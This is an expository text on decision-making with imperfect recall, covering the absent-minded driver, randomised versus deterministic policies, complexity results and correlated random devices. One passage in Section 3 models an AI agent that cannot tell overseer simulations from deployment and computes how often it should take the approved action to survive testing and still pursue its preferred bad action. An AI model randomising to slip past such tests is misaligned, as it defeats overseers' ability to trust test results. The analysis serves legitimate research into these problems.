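The driver's problem violates the first. We can assign his payoffs to visits so that they add up, with 0 for either action at the first exit and, at the second, 4 for leaving and 1 for continuing. But he reaches the second exit only if he continued at the first, so it isn't enough for payoffs to be a sum over the visits that happen. Conitzer warns of a similar problem with information. An action's value may come mostly from improving what the agent knows later, and such indirect effects need not add up even when the direct payoffs do.

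### The convexity test

When the value V isn't linear in a set's probabilities, it helps to check whether V is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it. If it is, a policy that mixes several actions is worth no more than the weighted average of the values of taking each one for certain. That average can't exceed the value of the best action, so a deterministic policy is optimal.

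With several information sets, V only has to be convex in each set's probabilities while the others stay fixed. The set-by-set argument for trees without absentmindedness then applies, with a convex function in place of a linear one.

With two actions, V is convex if its second derivative is never negative between 0 and 1. The driver's second derivative is 2(c − b), where b is the payoff at the second exit and c is the payoff at the motel at the end of the road. So if c is at least as large as b, he does not need to randomise.

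If the number of visits is fixed and only the number of times the agent chooses R matters, one can read the answer off the payoffs. List them for zero choices of R, one choice, two choices and so on. V is convex if each step in the list is at least as large as the one before. Suppose, as an illustration, that Beauty wakes three times and gets 1 if she makes the same choice every time and 0 otherwise. The payoffs for zero to three choices of R are 1, 0, 0, 1, so the steps are −1, 0 and 1. The value is

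(1 − q)³ + q³ = 1 − 3q + 3q²,

where *q* is the probability of R. It is 1 at both ends and falls to ¼ in the middle, so a coin is the worst thing she could use. Problems that reward doing the same thing every time tend to be of this kind.

Failing the test doesn't mean that randomising helps. The driver with payoffs of 0, 4 and 3 has V(p) = 4p − p², which is not convex but rises all the way to p = 1, so a deterministic policy is still optimal.

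### The slope test

The remaining tests require knowing the best deterministic policy, or all the best ones if several tie. Suppose the agent follows such a policy except at one information set, where it takes a different action with a small probability ε at each visit. The value changes by Sε plus terms in ε² and higher powers. If the slope S is positive, the first term outweighs the rest when ε is small enough, so the agent does better than the best deterministic policy and the randomisation gap is positive.

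S is easy to calculate from the payoffs. For each visit that the policy makes to the information set, work out how much the payoff would change if the agent took the other action on that visit alone. Multiply each change by the chance probability of the visit and add up the results. Changes from two or more departures on the same path come with a factor of ε² or smaller, so they don't affect S. For the driver who always continues, leaving at the first exit alone changes the payoff from 1 to 0, and leaving at the second exit alone changes it from 1 to 4. So S = −1 + 3 = 2, and a small chance of leaving helps. (Up to a scale factor, S is also the gain that causal decision theory assigns to a single departure, as a later section explains.)

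Conitzer describes a game with three wakings and no coin toss in which Beauty presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, 0 if twice and 100 if three times. Her best deterministic policy is always Left, which is worth 200. Pressing Right at just one waking would add 100, so S = 3 × 100 = 300. The value of pressing Right with probability *q* at each waking is 200 + 300q − 1200q² + 800q³, which peaks at about 221 when *q* is about 0.15.

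The test is more useful when the answer is less obvious, as in the philosopher James Shaw's "Waking Game", which Conitzer reviews. A fair coin determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or four times (tails). On heads, Left pays 400 and Right pays 200. On tails, there is one payment for the whole sequence:

- 200 if she presses Right every time, or Left on Monday and Right at least once later;
- 100 if she presses Left every time, or Right on Monday and Left at least once later.

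Always pressing Left is worth 250, and always pressing Right is worth 200. Shaw rules out randomising, so on his terms the best policy is always Left. To see whether the restriction matters, consider one press of Right at a time. On heads it costs her 200. On tails it changes nothing on Monday, but on any of the other three days it adds 100. Therefore

S = ½ × (−200) + ½ × (0 + 100 + 100 + 100) = 50.

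Since S is positive, Shaw's rule lowers the value she can achieve. The full value is 250 + 50q − 300q² + 200q³, where *q* is again the probability of Right. Its maximum is about 252.2, at *q* ≈ 0.09, which is a little over 2 more than she can achieve under the rule.

The test needs to start from the best deterministic policy. Suppose the driver's payoffs are 0, 4 and 3 and he always leaves. His expected payoff then rises at an initial rate of 4 as the probability of continuing increases from zero. This shows only that always leaving is a bad policy, because always continuing is the best policy and randomising cannot improve on it.

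### When small changes give the wrong answer

If every small departure lowers the value, the best deterministic policy is at least a local maximum. It may still be far from the best policy overall. As an illustration, suppose Beauty wakes exactly three times, chooses L or R each time, and gets 1, 0, 6 or 0 for choosing R zero, one, two or three times. If she chooses R with probability *q*, the value is

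V(q) = (1 − q)³ + 18q²(1 − q).

The first term is the chance of no R's times the payoff of 1. The second is the chance of exactly two R's, 3q²(1 − q), times the payoff of 6. Her best deterministic policy is never to choose R, which is worth 1. A single R at any of the three wakings lowers her payoff by 1, so S = −3 and the policy easily passes the slope test. The table shows what happens at larger values of q.

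| Probability of R | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 0.66 | 2.71 |
| 0.8 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0 |

The value falls at first because the payoff of 6 requires two R's, which are much rarer than one when *q* is small. It returns to 1 at *q* ≈ 0.17 and climbs to about 2.7 at *q* ≈ 0.66.

If the payoff for exactly two R's is 2 instead of 6, "never R" becomes the best policy. S is still −3, because a single R still has a payoff of −1. With independent choices, Beauty gets exactly two R's with probability at most 4/9, and a payoff of 2 is too small to make up for the other outcomes. Randomising helps only if the payoff for two R's exceeds about 2.15. The slope at "never R" doesn't depend on that payoff, so it can't show whether randomising helps.

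The same thing can happen in problems that nobody designed to show it. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that an overseer may test in simulation before deploying it. The agent cannot tell simulation from deployment. In deployment, it gets 10 for the action it prefers, which the overseer considers bad, and 1 for the good action. If it takes the bad action in a simulation, the process ends and it gets 0. The overseer runs a simulation with probability 4/5, up to two in total.

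If the overseer makes this random decision afresh before each possible simulation, the agent faces no simulations with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16 and two with probability 0.64. Let *g* be the probability that it takes the good action. The value of its policy is then

V(g) = (10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The first factor is the agent's expected payoff once deployed, and the second is its probability of being deployed. Always taking the bad action is worth 2, and always taking the good one is worth 1. Starting from "always bad", a single good action lowers the payoff by 9 if there is no simulation and raises it by 10 if there is exactly one. With two simulations it changes nothing, because the agent passes the first and fails the second. So S = 0.2 × (−9) + 0.16 × 10 = −0.2, and "always bad" passes the slope test. But the agent does best by taking the good action with probability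 *g* ≈ 0.55, which is worth about 2.43.

An agent with several information sets may have to change its behaviour at more than one of them to reach the optimum. In the last section's example with the actions L, C, R, X and Y, the best deterministic policy is to play R and Y, and adding a small chance of any one of L, C or X lowers its value. To reach the optimum, the agent has to both mix L with R and switch from Y to X.

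A slope of exactly zero does not show whether a small departure from a policy would improve it. The 2026 paper gives the formula 16x²(1 − x)², which has a slope of zero at both deterministic policies, x = 0 and x = 1. Both are worth 0, the lowest possible value, while x = ½ is worth 1. Checking small departures directly would reveal the improvement, because the value at x = 0.01 is already above zero. The example is also a problem for regret matching, a family of algorithms that shift probability towards actions that would have done better so far. Unless these algorithms start at exactly ½, their first step takes them to 0 or 1, and they stay there.

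When a problem passes the slope test but is neither linear nor convex, the only safe course is to compare values across the whole range of policies. With one information set and two actions, this is a routine matter of finding every point where the slope of V is zero and comparing the values there with those at 0 and 1. It gets much harder with more actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, even in trees with a single information set and at most three moves on a path, including chance moves. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case.

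Searching by small improvements is much faster but can stop too early, for the same reason that the slope test can mislead. In the 2026 paper, one randomly generated problem had a tree of about 12,000 nodes. Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the overall maximum, took nearly two hours to find a policy worth 1.00. Slope-following methods took seconds, and their typical runs ended at policies worth 0.90 to 0.97.

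## Finding the best deterministic policy and measuring what it gives up

An agent that cannot randomise can do no better than the best deterministic policy, so it needs to find that policy. The same policy is the baseline for measuring how much other agents gain by randomising. Finding it is sometimes trivial and sometimes very hard.

### Checking every deterministic policy

The surest method is to list all the deterministic policies, calculate the value of each and keep the best. If there are ℓ information sets, with m₁, m₂, …, m_ℓ actions, the number of deterministic policies is

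m₁ × m₂ × … × m_ℓ.

With two actions at every set, there are 1,024 policies for ten sets, about a million for twenty and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The number of distinct policies is a little smaller, because policies that differ only at sets they never reach are equivalent. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count such policies as one in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*.

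Repeated visits to indistinguishable decision points don't increase the number of deterministic policies. A driver who passes 100 identical exits still has only two, always exit or always continue, and they are easy to compare.

If the tree has no chance moves, the agent doesn't need the list. Each deterministic policy then leads down a single path, and the agent can follow any path that never takes two different actions at the same information set. It can go through the end points, rule out those whose paths break this rule, and choose the best of the rest. For the driver, this rules out home and leaves the disastrous area and the motel, so he should continue to the motel. With chance moves, a policy can lead to several end points, and the best ones may require different actions at the same information set, so the agent has to weigh them against each other.

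### Improving one information set at a time

When the list is too long, one shortcut is to start from some policy, change the action at one information set if that raises the value, and repeat until no single change helps. This always ends, because the value rises at each step and there are finitely many policies. But it can end at a poor policy, as it did in the left-right tree, and there is no limit to how much worse that policy can be than the best one. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) point out that in their version of that tree, "left both times" is worth 1 and no single change improves it, even if "right both times" is worth a million.

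In the left-right tree, the agent could find the best policy by looking for the highest payoff. That doesn't work in general when there are chance moves. For example, suppose chance picks one side of a square, each with probability ¼, and the agent visits the two corners at its ends, painting each one red or blue. It knows which corner it is at but remembers nothing about the other one. It gets 1 if the two colours differ and 0 if they match.

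The agent has four information sets, one for each corner, and 16 deterministic policies. The best ones give opposite corners the same colour, which makes every side a success and is worth 1. Suppose a search that changes one corner at a time starts with two neighbouring corners red and the other two blue. This policy succeeds on two of the four sides, so it is worth ½. Repainting any one corner fixes one side and spoils another, so the value stays at ½ and the search stops. To reach 1, the agent has to change two corners at once.

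Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, give a less symmetrical example with a chance move and three information sets. One policy takes the best action at each set, given its actions at the other two, and is worth 2. The best policy is worth (5 − ε)/2, which is nearly 2.5 when ε is small.

Even reaching a policy that no single change can improve can take a long time. The square is a small case of the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two group so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study policies, possibly randomised, that no change at a single information set can improve. They use a local-search version of maximum cut to prove that finding such a policy is complete for a class called PLS if the number of actions per set is bounded. For problems in this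 class, step-by-step improvement always ends, but no known method always finds an endpoint quickly. The result applies when the agent wants extremely high precision. If the agent ignores small improvements, the search is fast, though it may still end at a poor policy.

### Which versions of the problem are hard

In the table, "fast" means that some method takes time bounded by a fixed power of the tree's size.

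| Kind of tree | Best deterministic policy | Best independently randomised policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect recall | Fast | Fast, same value |
| A-loss recall (explained below) | Fast | Fast, same value |
| No absentmindedness, any other forgetting | NP-hard | NP-hard, same value |
| Absentmindedness, one information set | Fast | NP-hard |
| Absentmindedness, no chance moves | Fast | NP-hard |

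Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that, in games between two players with opposed interests, it is NP-hard to determine whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee itself a given payoff. They also gave a fast method for players with perfect recall. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues showed which simple trees remain hard for an agent with no opponent.

Their proof for trees without absentmindedness starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the decision problem built from it, chance picks one condition at random, and the agent gives a truth value for each of the condition's three variables in turn. The agent knows which variable it is answering for but not which condition chance picked, and it forgets its earlier answers.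 It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise.

A deterministic policy gives one answer for each variable, so it is an assignment of truth values. Its value is 1 exactly when that assignment satisfies every condition. A fast way to find the best deterministic policy would therefore solve 3SAT, which is NP-hard. The trees in this proof have only two actions per set and four moves per path, including the chance move. The same paper also proves hardness for trees with three actions per set and three moves per path.

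Accepting a nearly optimal policy doesn't always make the search easier. If every condition has three different variables, an agent that tosses a fair coin for each answer fails a condition with probability 1/8, so its policy is worth 7/8. The procedure from Section 2 quickly turns this into a deterministic policy worth at least as much, but doing reliably better is hard. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-hard to distinguish trees in which some policy reaches a target value from trees in which every policy misses it by that margin.

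With a single information set, the best deterministic policy is easy to find, because there are only as many policies as actions. The problem is NP-hard for these trees only when the policy can be randomised, because the probabilities must then be chosen. The 2023 paper also shows that these trees have no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless the complexity classes NP and ZPP are equal, which would be a great surprise. Such a scheme would find a policy whose expected payoff falls short of the best by at most any chosen fraction ε of the payoff range, in time polynomial in the tree's size and 1/ε. The result does not rule out methods that are fast at a fixed precision, such as 1%, but slow down sharply as the precision increases.

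The 2024 paper shows that choosing the probabilities remains NP-hard without chance moves, even with only one information set that no path visits more than twice. An agent restricted to deterministic policies can solve the same trees by crossing out end points.

There may also be no exact way to write down the best randomised policy. The 2023 paper constructs a tree with one information set and the value

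V(x) = x + x² − (16/3)x⁶.

The maximum is at x ≈ 0.584, which is half the real solution of y⁵ − y − 1 = 0. No formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots expresses that solution, but a computer can approximate the best policy as closely as one likes. A deterministic policy can always be written exactly, because it is a list of actions. The best policy is worth about 0.71, while the two deterministic policies are worth 0 and −10/3.

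Gimbert and colleagues proved that deciding whether a randomised policy can reach a target value exactly is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For deterministic policies, the exact question is in NP, because one can quickly check the value of a proposed policy.

### Forgetting only one's own actions

A-loss recall is a kind of imperfect recall that keeps the problem easy. Take any two decision points in the same information set. Čermák and colleagues require that one of two things be true:

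- the agent took the same sequence of actions on the way to both points; or
- at some earlier information set, the agent took one action on the way to the first point and a different action on the way to the second.

Under A-loss recall, anything the agent forgets can be traced to forgetting one of its own actions. The left-right tree has A-loss recall. An agent that sees a coin toss and then forgets the result does not, because the result was a chance event and not the agent's action. The painter of the square's corners and the driver don't have A-loss recall either.

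Such forgetting does not harm an agent that follows a deterministic policy, because the agent can work out its past actions from the policy. An algorithm can find the best policy by first splitting each information set into parts so that the agent remembers all its actions. It then solves this perfect-recall problem by working backwards from the end points. Finally, it merges the parts again, using at each set the action chosen for the part that the policy can reach. The policy can reach at most one part of each set, because the parts differ in some earlier action and the policy fixes that action. The merged policy has the same value as the policy for the perfect-recall problem.

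Čermák and colleagues also report that under A-loss recall, a policy that is best from the standpoint of each information set is ex ante optimal. This can only be true if the agent may revise its later choices along with the current one. No change at a single set improves on "left both times", so changing one set at a time can still get stuck in a tree with A-loss recall. The easy cases also become harder when there is an opponent, and Čermák and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the best guaranteed payoff is then NP-hard even with A-loss recall.

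Between A-loss recall and the hardest cases, the difficulty depends on how much the agent can forget. Carminati and colleagues study trees in which the agent always knows how many moves have taken place, which rules out absentmindedness. The size of their representation grows at most in proportion to

N × (b + 1)^(k + 1),

where N is the number of nodes, b is the largest number of actions at any set, and k measures how much information the agent can forget. If k is small, even a large tree may be manageable. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can remove b from the bound and leave only a function of k times a fixed power of N. This is true even for a single agent.

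### How large the gap can be

Three families of problems show how differently the randomisation gap can behave. In each, the agent has one information set with two actions.

The first has a single member, the three-step problem from Section 2. The second is a driver who passes *n* identical exits, of which only the last pays 1. Everything else pays 0. To get the 1, he must continue n − 1 times and then leave, so if he continues with probability *c*, his value is cⁿ⁻¹(1 − c). This is highest at c = 1 − 1/n, where it equals

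(1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

In the third family, Beauty wakes *k* times and gets 1 unless she chooses the same action every time. If she chooses one of the actions with probability *q*, her value is 1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ. A fair coin is best and gives 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ.

| Problem | Best deterministic value | Best randomised value | Gap | Value with perfect recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps | 1 | 1.829 | 0.829 | 10 |
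| Last of 2 exits | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Last of 3 exits | 0 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 1 |
| Last of 10 exits | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 1 |
| Last of 100 exits | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 2 wakings, not all the same | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 wakings, not all the same | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 wakings, not all the same | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1 |

For the driver with *n* exits, the gap in value between the best randomised and best deterministic policies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. The ratio of the two values is infinite, but with 100 exits randomising adds almost nothing. He needs a way to count exits. Beauty's task gets easier with more wakings, because her coins are less likely to all land the same way. A deterministic policy still always fails, so with many wakings it gives up almost the whole range of payoffs.

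It can't give up more than that, and a short argument gives a tighter limit. Take an information set with two actions that the agent visits at most *k* times, and let M be the highest payoff in the tree. Imagine that the agent, following its best randomised policy, draws a list of *k* actions in advance and uses them in order. If one action has probability *p*, all the entries on the list are the same with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at least 2¹⁻ᵏ. When that happens, the agent behaves as it would under a deterministic policy, so on average it gets at most D, the best deterministic value. Otherwise it gets at most M. Therefore

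R − D ≤ (1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ)(M − D).

Beauty's problem reaches this limit, so no problem with two actions and at most *k* visits to a single set can have a larger gap relative to M − D. For the original driver, the limit is ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5, well above his gap of 1/3.

The argument extends to several information sets if 2¹⁻ᵏ is replaced by the product of m¹⁻ᵏ over all the sets, where *m* is the number of actions at a set and *k* is the largest number of times a single path visits it. A set that no path visits twice contributes a factor of 1, so without absentmindedness the product is 1 and the limit is zero, which is Isbell's result again. An agent with no random device can use the formula to calculate the most it could be missing, without solving for the best randomised policy.

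### Memoryless policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, met the same problem in another form. They model it as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see the environment's state directly. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, chooses an action and gets a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action.

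An agent with a memoryless policy chooses each action using only the current observation. Each observation then works as an information set, and if an observation can recur, the agent is absentminded.

For example, a machine might have two buttons, only one of which works at any time. Pressing the working button gives a reward of 1 and makes the other button the working one. Pressing the button that doesn't work does nothing. The machine always looks the same. An agent that always presses the left button gets at most one reward, so its long-run average is 0 per step. If it presses left with probability *p*, the average is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ½ when *p* = ½. An agent that remembered its last successful press could alternate and get a reward of 1 at almost every step.

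Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, responded to this kind of problem by including randomised policies in the search. Williams and Singh later ran experiments on learning such policies, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. They noted that the usual alternative, using memory to estimate the hidden state, takes a great deal of computation.

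Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in the worst case, a result that *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits to Littman. The paper also reports that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems, and that some simple learning methods often find good ones.

An agent does not need to randomise at a recurring observation if the observation occurs in only one hidden state, the process has no final step, and the agent maximises a sum of rewards discounted at a constant rate. Each time the agent sees the observation, it faces the same future, given its policy elsewhere, so an action that is best on one visit is best on all of them. The two-button machine is different because one observation covers two states that need different actions.

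### A benchmark of 61 problems

The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues compares methods for finding good randomised policies on 61 problems of three types. The first type is built on the simulation test from Section 3. In the second, the agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable people it has found but must forget the others for privacy, so it may pick the same unsuitable person again. The third type is randomly generated trees.

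Gurobi, which searches for the overall maximum, finished on 17 of the 61 problems. Most runs had a four-hour limit. The other methods search only for a policy where small changes in the probabilities bring almost no first-order gain, and they count as converged when they reach one. They include gradient descent and AMSGrad, which follow the slope of the value, and regret matching and RM+, a variant that resets negative regrets to zero.

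| Method | Converged | Matched the best value found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

AMSGrad converged most often, but it was also tuned the most. Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings of it on each problem and kept the fastest. They tried four for gradient descent, and regret matching has no settings to adjust. On a candidate-search problem with 2.2 million nodes, regret matching converged in 2 hours 22 minutes to a policy worth 16.36. Gradient descent reached 16.20 but hit its limit before converging.

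Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. On the random tree in Section 3 the faster methods fell only a little short, but the paper's appendix gives a family of formulas on which both gradient descent and regret matching can do very badly. One member is

V(x) = 10(x¹⁰ − 0.1)².

The policy's value is 0.1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x ≈ 0.79 and then rises to 8.1 at x = 1. A method that starts at a random point has about a 79% chance of starting to the left of this minimum and ending at x = 0. The best policy here is deterministic, and comparing x = 0 with x = 1 would find it.

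The benchmark reports the values of the policies that the methods found, but not the value of the best deterministic policy. It therefore does not measure the randomisation gap, and even a high value does not show that randomising helped. Checking every deterministic policy would be easy for one of the problems that the paper plots, which has three information sets. Another has about 800, and even with only two actions at each, there would be more than 10²⁴⁰ deterministic policies to compare.

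## Choosing a random device, or using memory instead

Tossing a coin at each exit raises the driver's value from 1 to 4/3, while tossing one in the bar adds nothing, even if the coins are identical. The value depends on how the result at one exit relates to the result at the other, and some relations would be better for him than independence.

### Six ways to equip the driver

Suppose a device shows the driver "continue" or "leave" at each exit, and he obeys it. (Whether a rational driver has reason to obey is a question for the next section.) Let *c* be the probability that it shows "continue", and assume this is the same at both exits. Let *d* be the probability that it has "continue" for the first exit and "leave" for the second, which is the only combination that gets him home. He ends up at the motel if it has "continue" for both, which happens with probability c − d. His value is therefore

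V = 4d + (c − d) = c + 3d.

| What the driver uses | *c* | *d* | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No device | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One coin toss before departure | any | 0 | *c*, so at most 1 |
| A fair coin at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| A coin at each exit, 2/3 for "continue" | 2/3 | 2/9 | 4/3 |
| Opposite instructions in random order | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| One remembered bit | 1, then 0 | 1 | 4 |

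Without a device, the driver always continues. A toss in the bar gives the driver the same instruction at both exits, so *d* is zero. With a separate toss at each exit, *d* is c(1 − c). The expected payoff is then ½ + ¾ = 1.25 with the fair coin and 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 with the biased one.

In the fifth row, a friend writes "continue" on one card and "leave" on another, shuffles them, and puts one at each exit. Half the time "leave" comes first and the driver gets 0. Otherwise he continues at the first exit, leaves at the second and gets 4, so the average is 2.

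In the last row he has a switch that he flips when he passes an exit. He continues if the switch is off and leaves if it is on, so he gets home every time. His probability of continuing is now 1 at the first exit and 0 at the second.

If that probability has to be the same at both exits, no device can beat the cards. The driver gets home only if the first instruction is "continue" and the second is "leave", so *d* cannot exceed *c* or 1 − *c*. The value is therefore at most 4*c* when *c* is below ½, and at most 3 − 2*c* when it is above. This limit is 2 at *c* = ½ and lower everywhere else.

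Partial correlation can also help. If each instruction is "continue" half the time and the correlation between them is *r*, the value is 1.25 − 0.75*r*. This ranges from 0.5, when the instructions always match, to 2, when they always differ. Any correlation below −1/9 gives a higher value than the best independent coin.

The expected payoff from using the cards is always the average of the payoffs at the two exits. With payoffs of 0, 4 and 1.9, the cards raise the expected payoff from 1.9 to 2, while an independent coin adds only 0.005.

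The advantage can be far larger on a longer road. If the driver passes 100 exits and only the last pays 1, independent coins give him about 0.004. Suppose instead that the friend tosses one coin to set all the cards. On heads, every card reads "continue" except the one at the last exit, which reads "leave". On tails, the cards are reversed. Each exit has "leave" half the time, yet the driver gets the prize with probability ½. Unlike shuffling two cards, this method requires the friend to know which exit is last.

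### Deterministic rules that read a random signal

A driver without a coin may still be able to randomise using something he sees, so one has to check what an agent can observe before concluding that it cannot randomise. Suppose that at each exit he sees the last digit of the number plate on the car ahead, that all ten digits are equally likely, and that the digits at the two exits are independent. He could leave on 0, 1 or 2 and continue on anything else. He would then continue with probability 0.7, independently at each exit, and his expected payoff would be 4 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.49 = 1.33. In the original tree, which leaves out the number plates, this rule counts as an independently randomised policy.

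The alternative is to add the digit to the tree as a chance move before each decision, which splits the driver's one information set into ten. In this larger tree his rule is deterministic, and the randomisation gap almost disappears. Two equally likely signals would let a deterministic driver get 1.25, and three would let him get exactly 4/3. With ten, he gets 1/300 less than that because he can only choose probabilities in steps of 0.1.

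Some absentmindedness remains, since both cars may show the same digit. A signal that never repeats, such as a random number between 0 and 1 drawn afresh at each visit, removes it. To imitate a policy that gives three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the agent takes the first action if the number is below 0.2, the second if it is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the third if it is above 0.7. The agent can imitate any independently randomised policy this way. Conversely, any deterministic rule based on such a signal produces some set of action probabilities at each information set. The best deterministic value in the larger tree is therefore R, the best randomised value in the original one.

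The friend's cards also remove the absentmindedness, with only two signals. No trip passes two identical cards, so no path enters either new information set twice. By Isbell's result, some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, and obeying the cards is one such policy. Its value exceeds R for the original tree because the signals are not independent.

A signal can also beat R by carrying information about the driver's location. If cars near the second exit tend to have local plates, the digits or letters on them are a partial substitute for memory.

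### Pseudorandom numbers and identical copies

A pseudorandom number generator is a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and inputs always produce the same output. If the driver's generator restarts from one seed at every exit, it gives him the same instruction twice, so *d* is zero and he gains nothing. Picking the seed at random in the bar doesn't help, because that is an advance lottery.

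If a random number generator keeps its place in the sequence between exits, the driver can look for a seed whose sequence starts with "continue, leave", which will get him home every time. This works only because the generator's place in the sequence records how many exits he has passed, so he is using it as a memory even if he thinks of it as a source of random numbers.

Copies of one program face the same problem. Suppose that the company in the recommendation example from Tewolde and colleagues has ten phones and ten kinds of content to try. If every phone runs the same generator from the same seed, with the same inputs, all ten show the same kind, however random the choice looks. With independent draws, the company tries 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, different kinds on average. If the phones have serial numbers ending in different digits, each can use its own digit to choose, and the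 company tries all ten. The phones are then no longer in indistinguishable situations, so they can again use information instead of randomness.

Giving each copy a different seed is a compromise that works in practice. The copies then act differently without anyone deciding in advance which copy does what. Strictly, though, each copy also observes its seed, so the seed belongs in the tree.

### Do the opposite instructions need quantum physics?

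In *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem*, Cabello and Calsamiglia propose a way for the driver to get a payoff of 2. Before the trip, he places one particle of an entangled pair at each exit. When he reaches an exit, he measures the particle there, using the same measurement at both exits. Each result is "continue" or "leave" with equal probability, but the two particles always give opposite results.

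Their proof that 2 is the maximum treats the particles as a source of instructions. It shows that any permissible arrangement is a mixture of "continue at both" (worth 1), "leave at both" (worth 0) and opposite instructions in random order (worth 2). The value of a mixture is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed 2. The calculation doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and the friend's cards produce the same probabilities. Experiments that rule out an explanation by hidden instructions have to compare several kinds of measurement, and this scheme uses only one.

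Cabello and Calsamiglia reject the cards for another reason. They require the exits to be indistinguishable in principle, even to a driver who knows everything about the rest of the universe before he sets off. Such a driver could tell the exits apart if he knew how the cards fell, or the seed of a pseudorandom generator. They also argue that any classical mechanism that gives different results at the two exits makes the exits different, and that the driver could use the mechanism to send information from one exit to the other. With entangled particles, there is no fact in advance about which exit has which instruction.

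That is a coherent standard, but an ordinary coin fails it too. They acknowledge that the coin and the way the driver tosses it essentially fix the result of a classical toss, so even the policy worth 4/3 needs a "quantum coin". Quantum physics therefore can't explain the step from 4/3 to 2, which comes from negative correlation. In a decision tree, it is enough to stipulate that chance decides the order of the cards and that the driver doesn't see the result.

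Reading an entangled particle also sometimes lets the driver work out which exit he is at, although he could not tell the exits apart beforehand. If he follows the particles' instructions, he reaches the second exit only after reading "continue" at the first, and the second particle then always reads "leave". So when he reads "continue", he can infer that he is at the first exit. The same is true of the cards.

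In their version with three exits, the payoffs are 0 at the first exit, *n* at the second and 4 at the third. For *n* between 2 and 8, the best entangled state gives an expected payoff of (4 + *n*)/3. The friend can also match this with cards by shuffling one "leave" and two "continue" cards, which makes the driver equally likely to leave at each exit.

### How much memory the driver needs

The switch in the first table never fails. As an illustration of something less reliable, suppose that at the second exit the driver remembers the first with probability *m*, and otherwise feels just as he did at the first exit. If he remembers, he should leave. If he remembers nothing, let him continue with probability *c*. His value is

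V = 4c − 3(1 − m)c².

A driver who always continues unless he remembers an exit gets 1 + 3*m*. With *m* = 1/9, this is 4/3, so remembering one time in nine is as good as the best coin with no memory. Adding a coin then raises the value to 1.5. At *m* = 1/3, the value is 2, the same as with the cards. From that point on, the best *c* is 1, so the coin no longer helps.

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the agent's best value with perfect recall divided by its best value with the memory it has. For the driver, this ratio is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3. The definition allows the forgetful agent to randomise. If the driver could not, his ratio would be 4.

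The value of recall counts only the improvement from restoring what the agent once knew. In one example tree, the agent's best policy is worth 2/3 with imperfect recall and 3/2 with perfect recall. Also revealing the result of a chance move that the agent never saw would raise the value to 2, but the value of recall excludes this further improvement.

For trees without chance moves, a simple strategy gives an upper bound on the ratio between the best payoff with perfect recall and the best expected payoff with a random device. The agent picks an end point and, at each information set that the path there visits repeatedly, randomises over actions in the proportions in which they occur on the path. The path home contains one "continue" and one "leave", so the driver tosses a fair coin and gets home with probability ¼, which contributes 4 × ¼ = 1 to his expected payoff. Aiming for the motel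 is also worth 1. He can therefore expect at least 1, while perfect recall gives him at most 4, so the ratio is at most 4. The true ratio is only 3 because continuing with probability 2/3 takes advantage of the payoffs at both end points.

Some problems reach the bound. Berker and colleagues describe Lenny, who has to choose left for the first half of *n* rounds and right for the second half, but whose memory is reset after every round. One wrong choice ends the game with a value of 0, and success is worth 1. His best policy is to flip a fair coin in every round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With ten rounds, memory would multiply that value by 1,024, while the coin improves on a deterministic policy by less than 0.001.

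The companion example is like the forgotten coin toss in Section 2, but with *n* equally likely outcomes. The agent, Dory, succeeds with probability 1/n, so the value of recall is *n*. In a tree with a single chance move and no absentmindedness, the value of recall cannot exceed the number of outcomes of that move. When a tree has both chance moves and absentmindedness, the upper bounds multiply.

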